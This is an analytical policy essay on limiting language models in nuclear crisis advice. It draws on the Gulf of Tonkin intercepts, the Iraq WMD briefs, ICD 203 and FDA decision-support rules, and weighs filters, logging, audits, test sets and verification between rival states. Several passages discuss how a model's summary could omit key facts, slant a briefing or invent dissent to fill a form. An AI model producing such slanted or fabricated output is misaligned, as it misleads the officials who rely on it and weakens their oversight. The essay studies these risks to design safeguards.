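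By about 4 p.m. in Washington, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, were discussing whether an attack had happened. The version with "comrades" was one reason for the doubt. McNamara kept the strike aircraft ready but waited for Sharp to confirm the attack. About ninety minutes later Sharp called to say he was satisfied that it had happened, and McNamara let the strikes go ahead. Sharp had received the version with two lost ships, which he told a general "pins it down better than anything so far".

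Louis Giles, the NSA's policy director, disputes part of this account in the agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepts that no second attack took place, but argues that the agency sent out all its intercepts and told officials about its doubts, even doubts about a single word. He also argues that the strikes were based mainly on the sailors' reports, and quotes McNamara as telling the Senate that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor".

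Hanyok found from the transcript that a friendly senator had spoken those words and McNamara had agreed. McNamara had just called the intercepts one of the major factors, although he testified that he would have reached the same conclusion without them. The events of that afternoon make that claim hard to believe. Johnson recalled in his memoirs that experts had told him "two comrades" could mean either two boats or two men, so he heard about the doubts in a form that made the mistranslation sound reasonable.

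Hanyok suspects that staff deliberately made the intercepts fit the story of an attack, but concedes that no single document proves it. The intercepts could support a decision to bomb without anyone at the NSA recommending it. This case is better evidence of the danger of translation than the *mokusatsu* story, because the mistranslation arrived while McNamara was waiting for confirmation of an attack.

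### The president's daily briefs on Iraq

Before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its intelligence agencies reported that Saddam Hussein had revived his nuclear weapons programme and possessed biological and chemical weapons. After the war, investigators could not confirm any of this. The *WMD Report* (2005), by a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, examined what had gone wrong.

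The best-known failure is an October 2002 estimate in which the agencies stated their joint view. The commission considered the short daily briefs for the president and other senior officials "even more misleading" than the estimate. Their "attention-grabbing headlines and drumbeat of repetition" made it seem that many reports confirmed one another, when there were very few sources. The briefs sometimes reported signs of a weapons programme but not later information that cast doubt on them.

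The commission also found that some headlines were more alarming than their articles, and that readers could unintentionally add to the repetition. When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer often came as another brief, which other officials might also read. One official's question could therefore make a subject look more important to everyone, and a language model could write those extra briefs in minutes.

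Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons depended on a source known as "Curveball", whom no American intelligence officer had met. A reader who saw his claims in ten briefs might have counted them as ten pieces of evidence, even if none of the briefs recommended an invasion.

The analysts who had worked on Iraqi weapons all told the commission that political pressure had never made them change a judgement, which suggests that they kept analysis separate from policy, as Kent wanted. People don't always judge their own independence well, and the commission added that the analysts' workplace did not encourage scepticism. But if the analysts were right, the agencies got Iraq badly wrong even though they avoided the danger Kent feared most.

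The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so its report can't establish that the briefs led to the war or that better briefs would have prevented it.

### What Directive 203 requires

The Iraq estimate and the attacks of September 2001 prompted Congress to require regular evaluation of intelligence analysis. The standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

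The directive tells analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and to consider contrary information. They must not let a preference for a policy influence their judgements, or shape their work for "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". The directive does not explicitly forbid recommendations, and it even asks for "factors affecting opportunities for action", which is close to what Kendall and Gates wanted. If an analyst wrote that country X's leader would probably accept a call from the president, the president could easily take this as advice to make the call.

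The rules on sources are more concrete. Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, including age, access and possible bias, and separate what the sources report from what they themselves assume or conclude. They should also note significant disagreements between agencies. Under a companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements*, analysts should describe a source in the text wherever they cite it directly, and are encouraged to add an overall account of their sources. If staff had followed these rules earlier, they would have had to report the conflict between "comrades" and "boats" and tell readers how much of the biological weapons case came from one man.

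To express uncertainty, analysts must use a fixed scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the assessment that X is "probably" carrying out its announced exercise leaves a 20% to 45% chance that it is doing something else. The low end of the scale is a bigger problem for nuclear warning. In the earlier calculation, one strong report raised the probability of an attack to 4.8%, which an analyst would have to call "remote" or "almost no chance". Few presidents would infer from those words that the bombers might need to move. The directive partly addresses this problem by calling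 for analysts to assess alternatives when an unlikely event could have a large impact.

It also calls for the main message at the top. For the six reports about X, the main message would be that X is probably holding an exercise. The empty warhead store would come lower down, where a hurried reader might not reach it. An analyst who follows all of these standards still has to decide what the reader sees first.

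An assessment can meet a standard and still be wrong. Long after the Iraq estimate had begun to prove wrong, one of its main drafters told the Robb–Silberman commission that it still deserved an "A". The commission took this to mean that the estimate had met the standards of the time.

ODNI's directive does not mention AI, but it covers all the intelligence agencies' analytic products, so on a plain reading a page drafted by a model would have to meet the same standards as any other. But some of those standards assume a human author. An analyst can be asked which assumptions led to a judgement, whereas a model's answer to that question may not describe how it produced the text, so a person would have to take responsibility for the page.

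### Medical software that may recommend

American law lets medical software recommend a treatment, provided that a doctor can check why. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Developers can sell it without meeting the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) requirements for devices, which can include clearance or approval before sale. The software must meet four conditions:

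- It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or provides recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it counts as a device.

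The FDA has changed how it interprets the third condition. In a 2019 draft, it proposed to classify software by whether it "informs" or "drives" a patient's care, nearly the same distinction as in the proposed nuclear rule. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, a law firm's critique, called the distinction too fine. The FDA dropped that test in its final guidance of 2022, according to another law firm's analysis, Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). Under the new guidance, software had to offer options rather than a specific output or directive, and it could not support urgent decisions or replace the professional's judgement. A list of treatments could therefore be exempt, while a single recommendation could not. King & Spalding pointed out that a score for a patient's risk of disease would fail too, so the FDA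 was treating a forecast much like advice.

Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports that developers complained of having to "engineer artificial choice" even where clinical guidelines clearly favoured one treatment. A similar rule could have a worse effect in a nuclear headquarters. A model with only one sensible response to offer might add two reckless ones to complete the list, which would make the first look better than it was.

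Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may suggest one specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and earlier treatment. Judging that only one option is appropriate is most of the medical decision, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define how a developer should do this.

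The FDA still considers urgency, but now under the fourth condition, as two of its officials explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The agency reasons that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when people have to act fast. A program that predicts heart trouble at some point in the future can avoid the device requirements, but it becomes a regulated device if it predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours.

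The table compares the FDA's approach with the proposed nuclear rule. Every example except the alarm assumes that the software meets the law's other conditions.

| Medical output | FDA's approach in 2026 | Similar output about X | Proposed nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a patient's records | Exempt | Summary of forty cables | Permitted |
| Treatments in order of priority | Exempt | Responses in order of merit | Forbidden |
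| The only appropriate treatment | Device, requirements not enforced | "Disperse the bombers" | Forbidden |
| Long-term risk of heart trouble | Device, requirements not enforced | Chance of an attack this year | Not mentioned |
| Alarm for a stroke or sepsis | Regulated device | Cable marked "urgent" | Not mentioned |

The FDA is strictest about alarms, which resemble the urgent flags that the nuclear rule doesn't cover. This strictness seems right, because a doctor can question a ranked list of arthritis treatments over several appointments but has to respond to a stroke alarm at once.

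The fourth condition also has weaknesses. It requires that the software be meant to let doctors check its reasoning, but doctors may not do so, or may look at the evidence without taking it in, as some students seem to have done in the life-support experiment. The FDA also advises developers to avoid overloading doctors by "prioritizing the most decision-relevant information". Software that does this helps choose the evidence that doctors use to check it.

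### Time, training and rival sources

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software lists treatments for kidney failure. The agency expects the software's users to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the list. Most doctors can also get information without the software, by examining the patient again or ordering another test.

A president facing incoming missiles lacks the time to resolve doubts about the intelligence. Advisers in a slow crisis may have that time, but past failures show that they might not use it. Intelligence agencies had years to reconsider their assumptions about Iraq but did not. After the reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, officials launched strikes without waiting for a daylight search, which might have resolved doubts about whether the attack had happened.

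Training is harder to provide. Doctors see many patients and often learn how their treatment turned out, and the FDA recommends that developers describe the clinical studies they used to test their software. Nuclear advisers can practise in exercises, but they and the developers of their software have few real crises to learn from.

Rival sources existed in 1964, including the pilots' reports and the translation from San Miguel. The daily briefs on Iraq repeated a few sources in a way that made them look like rival ones. Several machine-written summaries of the same cables could create the same false impression. In the Tonkin case, the simplest check was to look up the Vietnamese word in the original message. According to Hanyok's reading of Johnson's memoirs, the experts offered the president an explanation of "comrades" without going back to that message.

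## How a rule could be written and checked

Neither the American intelligence agencies nor the FDA relies on a simple ban on advice. A nuclear headquarters could also limit a model according to how much time is available, how its text is labeled, who reads it, or what work people do alongside it. Most of these ideas appear only as a sentence or two in an article or workshop report, so applying them to a particular output takes some interpretation.

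### Five designs and four outputs

During the crisis with country X, a model has produced a list of twelve cables that mention the missile brigade, an English translation of the foreign minister's speech, a headline for the morning briefing, and a list of responses with the envoy ranked first. The headline, "Eleven launchers leave barracks with orders to be ready to fire by Friday", is accurate but leaves out the exercise that X announced in March. The table shows how five designs would treat each output.

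| Design | Search hits | Translation | Headline | Ranked options | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | The misleading headline gets through |
| Nothing that people lack time to validate | Permitted if staff can look for missing cables | Permitted if a linguist can check it | Permitted if staff can read the cables | Depends on what "validate" means | Staff lose the tool when they are busiest |
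| Disclosure of generative AI | Permitted with a label | Permitted with a label | Permitted with a label | Permitted with a label | A label doesn't show what the model left out |
| No model-written text for the head of state | Permitted | Staff only | Staff only | Staff only | People must write the last page, perhaps in minutes |
| Model output only beside an independent human summary | Permitted with the summary | Permitted with the summary | Permitted with the summary | Permitted with the summary | The model saves little work |

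The ban on recommendations is the easiest rule to explain, but it needs protection against function creep, the gradual spread of a tool into more sensitive decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, includes preventing function creep among its policy options. If the summarizer has a chat window, a busy officer can ask it to rank options. An office could replace the window with fixed commands such as "summarize" and "translate", but then nobody could ask the model what a summary had left out.

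### Enough time to check

The time-based design draws on a February 2025 workshop in Washington with 30 specialists in nuclear policy and AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), presenters were more concerned about outputs that supported a rapid decision and that nobody could validate than about outputs that people could validate without time pressure. A rule based on this distinction would keep the headline out of a ten-minute briefing but could allow it in a crisis lasting weeks.

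The ranked options are harder to classify. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) lists time for human review and a clear ground truth as separate signs that a use of AI is less risky. A ranking could have only the first. Staff with a week to spare can study the model's reasons for preferring the envoy, but they can't find out whether the envoy would work better than dispersing the bombers. Lin considers AI better suited to tasks with measurable results than to recommending courses of action.

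Checking also uses up the time that a model saves. If an officer needs five minutes to read each cable, reading forty takes 200 minutes. A model might summarize them in one minute, and comparing the summary with eight of the cables would take another 40. The officer would save 159 minutes but could easily miss an omission from the other 32 cables. Comparing the summary with all forty would save only the effort of writing it. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) likewise argue that in missile warning, the time spent verifying an AI's output could cancel out the time gained.

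Commanders can create time pressure too. Amoroso and colleagues cite reports in *+972 Magazine*, based on anonymous sources, about an Israeli system called Lavender that marked people in Gaza as possible targets. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing. The sources attributed the haste to pressure from superiors to keep up with the system, not to an approaching attack. A time-based rule would therefore need a minimum checking time that no commander could shorten. Staff would have to work without the model whenever they had less time than that, which is when they would most want to use it.

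### Labels, the last page and a second summary

Shanahan's proposal to require disclosure would not block any of the four outputs. He describes it as a minimum, and it would be easy to adopt. But a label with only the words "AI-assisted" would look the same whether the model had corrected an officer's spelling or chosen which of forty cables to mention. A label such as "A model selected these twelve cables from 3,000" would be more useful.

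The requirement covers assessments that support nuclear options, so it could miss wording borrowed from a regional report that never mentions nuclear weapons. An agency could prevent this by labelling every use of a model, but if nearly every page had a label, readers would soon stop noticing it. Even a label they noticed might not make them more careful. In the aircraft-identification experiment, people responded similarly to an AI and a human analyst, although quick judgements about silhouettes are only a rough guide to how officers would read a labelled briefing.

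A rule that keeps model-written text out of the president's briefing would protect the one person who can order a strike, and an inspector would have only one document to examine. It would also rule out a case that worries Lin, in which a fully automated chain runs from satellite data to a confident recommendation to the leader. That chain would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, because the leader would still make the final decision. Under the rule, a named officer would have to write the briefing, and the president could question that officer.

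However, the officer may know only what the model's summary contained. Rewriting the headline as "X's launchers are out and must be ready on Friday" would satisfy the rule but still leave out the exercise.

An independent human summary would deal with this better, as long as its author wrote it before seeing the model's version and didn't rely on the same search results. An officer who had read all six reports on X would probably mention the exercise, and advisers would see that the two accounts differed. The model's summary could even include the ranked options, because advisers could judge them against a separate account of the facts. But if somebody has to read every cable anyway, the model saves hardly any time, and a second officer could also provide a second opinion. The 2025 workshop report recommends comparing AI with such alternatives before adopting it.

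An office could save work by writing human versions of only a random sample of the summaries. Suppose that one model summary in 20 is badly slanted and that staff write their own versions of 20 of the month's 200 summaries. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad summary is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and it rises to about 95% over three months. Sampling would therefore probably reveal an unreliable model within three months, but it would not protect an adviser who relied on a slanted summary that staff hadn't checked.

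### What software can enforce

Provenance is easiest to enforce when a model may only copy sentences from its sources. Each sentence cites its source by number, and a simple program checks that the same words appear there. If the model writes its own sentences, the program can confirm only that the cited report exists. A person or another model has to judge whether the report supports the sentence.

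Neither check reveals an omission, but a tool could show unused sentences from the same part of the source. Beside the summary's mention of the flash near X's launchers, it would print "The sensor has had a fault since Monday and has given two false alarms." This would have exposed the worst choice in the alarming summary. The tool would not reveal that the model had left out a whole cable, and listing everything unused from forty cables would produce a document almost as long as the cables.

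A form with compulsory fields could keep a model from leaving doubt out of its summary. The model would have to enter the main judgement, its probability, who disagrees and on what evidence, so it could not omit the agencies' view that X was probably holding an exercise. But a model that has to fill in a dissent field might invent dissent, much as developers of medical software complained that they had to invent choices.

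Auditors can use logs to investigate a model's outputs afterwards. *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford policy memo by Solomon, proposes that an officer of at least O-5 rank (a lieutenant colonel or naval commander), or a civilian equivalent, approve any output before staff use it in crisis planning. The approver would record the prompt, the output and a brief justification. A central log would keep every output for at least five years, with the name of a supervisor. For summaries, the log would also need the source documents and the order in which the model received them, because an auditor can't find an omission without them.

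To look for failures in advance, staff could build a test set from bundles of invented reports. Each bundle would contain one detail that changes how the situation should be understood, and staff would count how often the model's summary keeps it. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Staff would therefore need about 300 tests without a mistake to show that the model fails less than 1% of the time, and about 30,000 to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. Software could generate that many variations, but they would still reflect the kinds of crisis that the staff had imagined.

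The tests should also include readers. The 2026 roundtable report recommends testing how people and AI perform together, and participants in the 2025 workshop agreed that more research is needed on how people react to framing and to patterns in lists of options. An office could give officers summaries that omit the sensor fault and count how many ask about the sensor.

### Agreeing on what counts as a recommendation

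A ban on recommendations could rely on an output filter, a program that checks the model's text before the user sees it and blocks anything that looks like advice. To build and test one, developers need examples that people have labelled, so the labellers have to agree on what counts as advice.

High agreement can be misleading when recommendations are rare. Imagine that two reviewers read the same 100 outputs and each marks ten as recommendations, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90 outputs. If they had marked ten each at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

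κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Experience elsewhere suggests that reviewers would struggle to tell description from advice. The FDA gave up its distinction between software that "informs" and software that "drives" a patient's care. In the crisis-hotline experiment, the researchers treated "flagged for risk of violence" as a description, but the participants' instructions linked that risk to calling the police, so another reviewer could reasonably have called it advice. Neither case shows how often reviewers would agree, so an agency would have to measure that on its own outputs. Reviewers would also need to understand both language models and nuclear operations. Participants in the 2026 roundtable observed that policymakers often know too little about models to write precise rules, while developers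 know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave there.

Even a fairly accurate filter can block more harmless summaries than recommendations. If 20 of 1,000 summaries contain a recommendation, a filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest will stop 18 recommendations and 49 harmless summaries. Because nearly three-quarters of the blocked summaries will be harmless, hurried staff may start to override the filter. A filter that blocked every sentence containing "should" would also delete advice from the documents themselves, such as an ambassador's plea for restraint.

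### Advice that a summary conceals

Even with a perfect filter, the headline about X would lead with the launchers and leave out the exercise. If the model had added "disperse the bombers", an adviser might have asked what justified such a serious step, gone back to the cables and found the announcement from March. Without the recommendation, the adviser has less reason to look, so the ban may make the slant harder to notice without removing it. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) says that AI's effect on "what commanders believe to be true" could be more consequential than giving AI direct authority over weapons.

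This is a serious objection to relying on the ban alone, but it doesn't show that allowing recommendations would help. The same model would write both the summary and the advice, so the adviser would probably read a slanted account followed by a recommendation that fits it. In the hotline experiment, biased instructions about what to do swayed even clinicians who could read the facts for themselves, while equally biased flags had no detectable effect. A ban therefore seems to remove the more persuasive form of influence, at least when readers also have the full facts. It could make matters worse if staff who wanted the bombers dispersed, and could no longer get that advice openly, slanted the summarizer's instructions instead.

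Auditors could still use the model's recommendations to check a summary, without showing them to decision-makers. They could give the model all forty cables, ask many times what it would recommend, and then ask again with only the summary. If it usually recommends waiting after reading the cables but dispersing the bombers after reading the summary, the summary has probably lost something important. The test would miss a bias that affected both sets of answers equally.

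### Checking at home

A government can inspect its own computers, read its own logs and question its own officers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on all nuclear-armed states to do this through fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The article warns that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, including the assumptions that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A summarizer poses a further difficulty because it could work as designed and still leave out the exercise. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, also wants reviews of the US arsenal to cover AI.

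In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check that they follow best practice. Solomon would let an oversight committee make surprise inspections and suspend systems. The committee would sit under the Defense Department, which also buys and uses the software, so the committee's independence would depend on who appointed its members and whether Congress saw its findings.

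A rule that rests on presidential policy can also change quickly. In June 2026 the Trump administration replaced a Biden administration memorandum on AI in national security. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, a privacy group's critique, notes that a framework published with the older memorandum prohibited certain uses. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that the new memorandum requires an annual review of key guidance to keep up with the technology. Officials could use that review to tighten a rule on summaries as they learn how models fail, but they could also use it to loosen the rule every year.

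In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose relying less on rules about what AI may do and more on a limit on the risk of disaster. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power, where by 1986 the US regulator had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear command, they suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year. Engineers would estimate the risk by mapping the steps that could lead to an accident in an event tree and multiplying their probabilities.

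This example with invented numbers shows how that might work for summaries. Suppose a dangerously misleading summary appears once in ten years, software misses one in ten of these, advisers miss one in ten of those the software missed, and a misled president orders a strike one time in 1,000. The annual risk is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is ten times the limit. If the advisers rely on the same incomplete search results as the software and miss everything it misses, the risk rises to one in 100,000.

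Nobody could estimate the last probability with any confidence, and Saltini and Pan accept that the overall risk may be impossible to quantify. The exercise would still help staff see which of their safeguards are likely to fail together.

### Checking a rival

The United States can't read the logs in a Chinese or Russian headquarters. Lin argues that verifying limits on AI would be very hard even with highly intrusive inspections. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but not software. Inspectors inside a building can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it, and Lin thinks a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose.

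A ban on recommendations would be especially hard to verify, because the same model on the same computer can either summarize or recommend. The difference may be one line of instructions, which an operator could change before inspectors arrived and restore after they left. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, sees no simple way to verify even the broader promise that humans will have the final say. A rival also could not check the estimate used for the numerical limit that Saltini and Pan propose.

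Lin concludes that states should not rely on mutual agreements to give up AI in their nuclear enterprises. He is mainly concerned with AI that could help one side destroy the other's nuclear forces, because a state that cheated would gain an advantage over one that complied. A ban on machine recommendations is different because much of the benefit goes to the state that obeys it. If Chinese staff secretly let a model rank their responses, Americans might be in more danger, but the United States would not become safer by doing the same. Officials who think machine advice would help them decide faster and better would disagree, and might see the ban as a concession to China.

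A norm that nobody can verify could still affect behavior inside each government. An officer under pressure to ask the model for a recommendation could refuse by citing the norm, and procurement staff could write it into contracts. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty on human control over military AI, but suggest putting the same principles into national doctrine and manuals as the next best option. They think this could eventually help create customary international law. Explaining those rules to rivals might also reduce a danger raised by participants in the 2025 workshop, that states will assume the worst about each other's use of AI.

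Governments may come to rely too much on the promise. Saltini and Pan warn that prescriptive commitments can create a false sense of security. A headquarters might stop checking its summaries because the model no longer gives advice. Kimball proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation, but these would not help here because a misleading headline isn't an action that software can block.

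Rivals could cooperate more easily on testing. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that some AI standards and testing practices are public because of the technology's commercial origins, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to classified programmes. It also argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. The United States and China could, for example, publish a shared set of invented crisis reports and each test its own summarizers on them in private. Each would learn how often its own software left out important details, without having to trust the other's scores.
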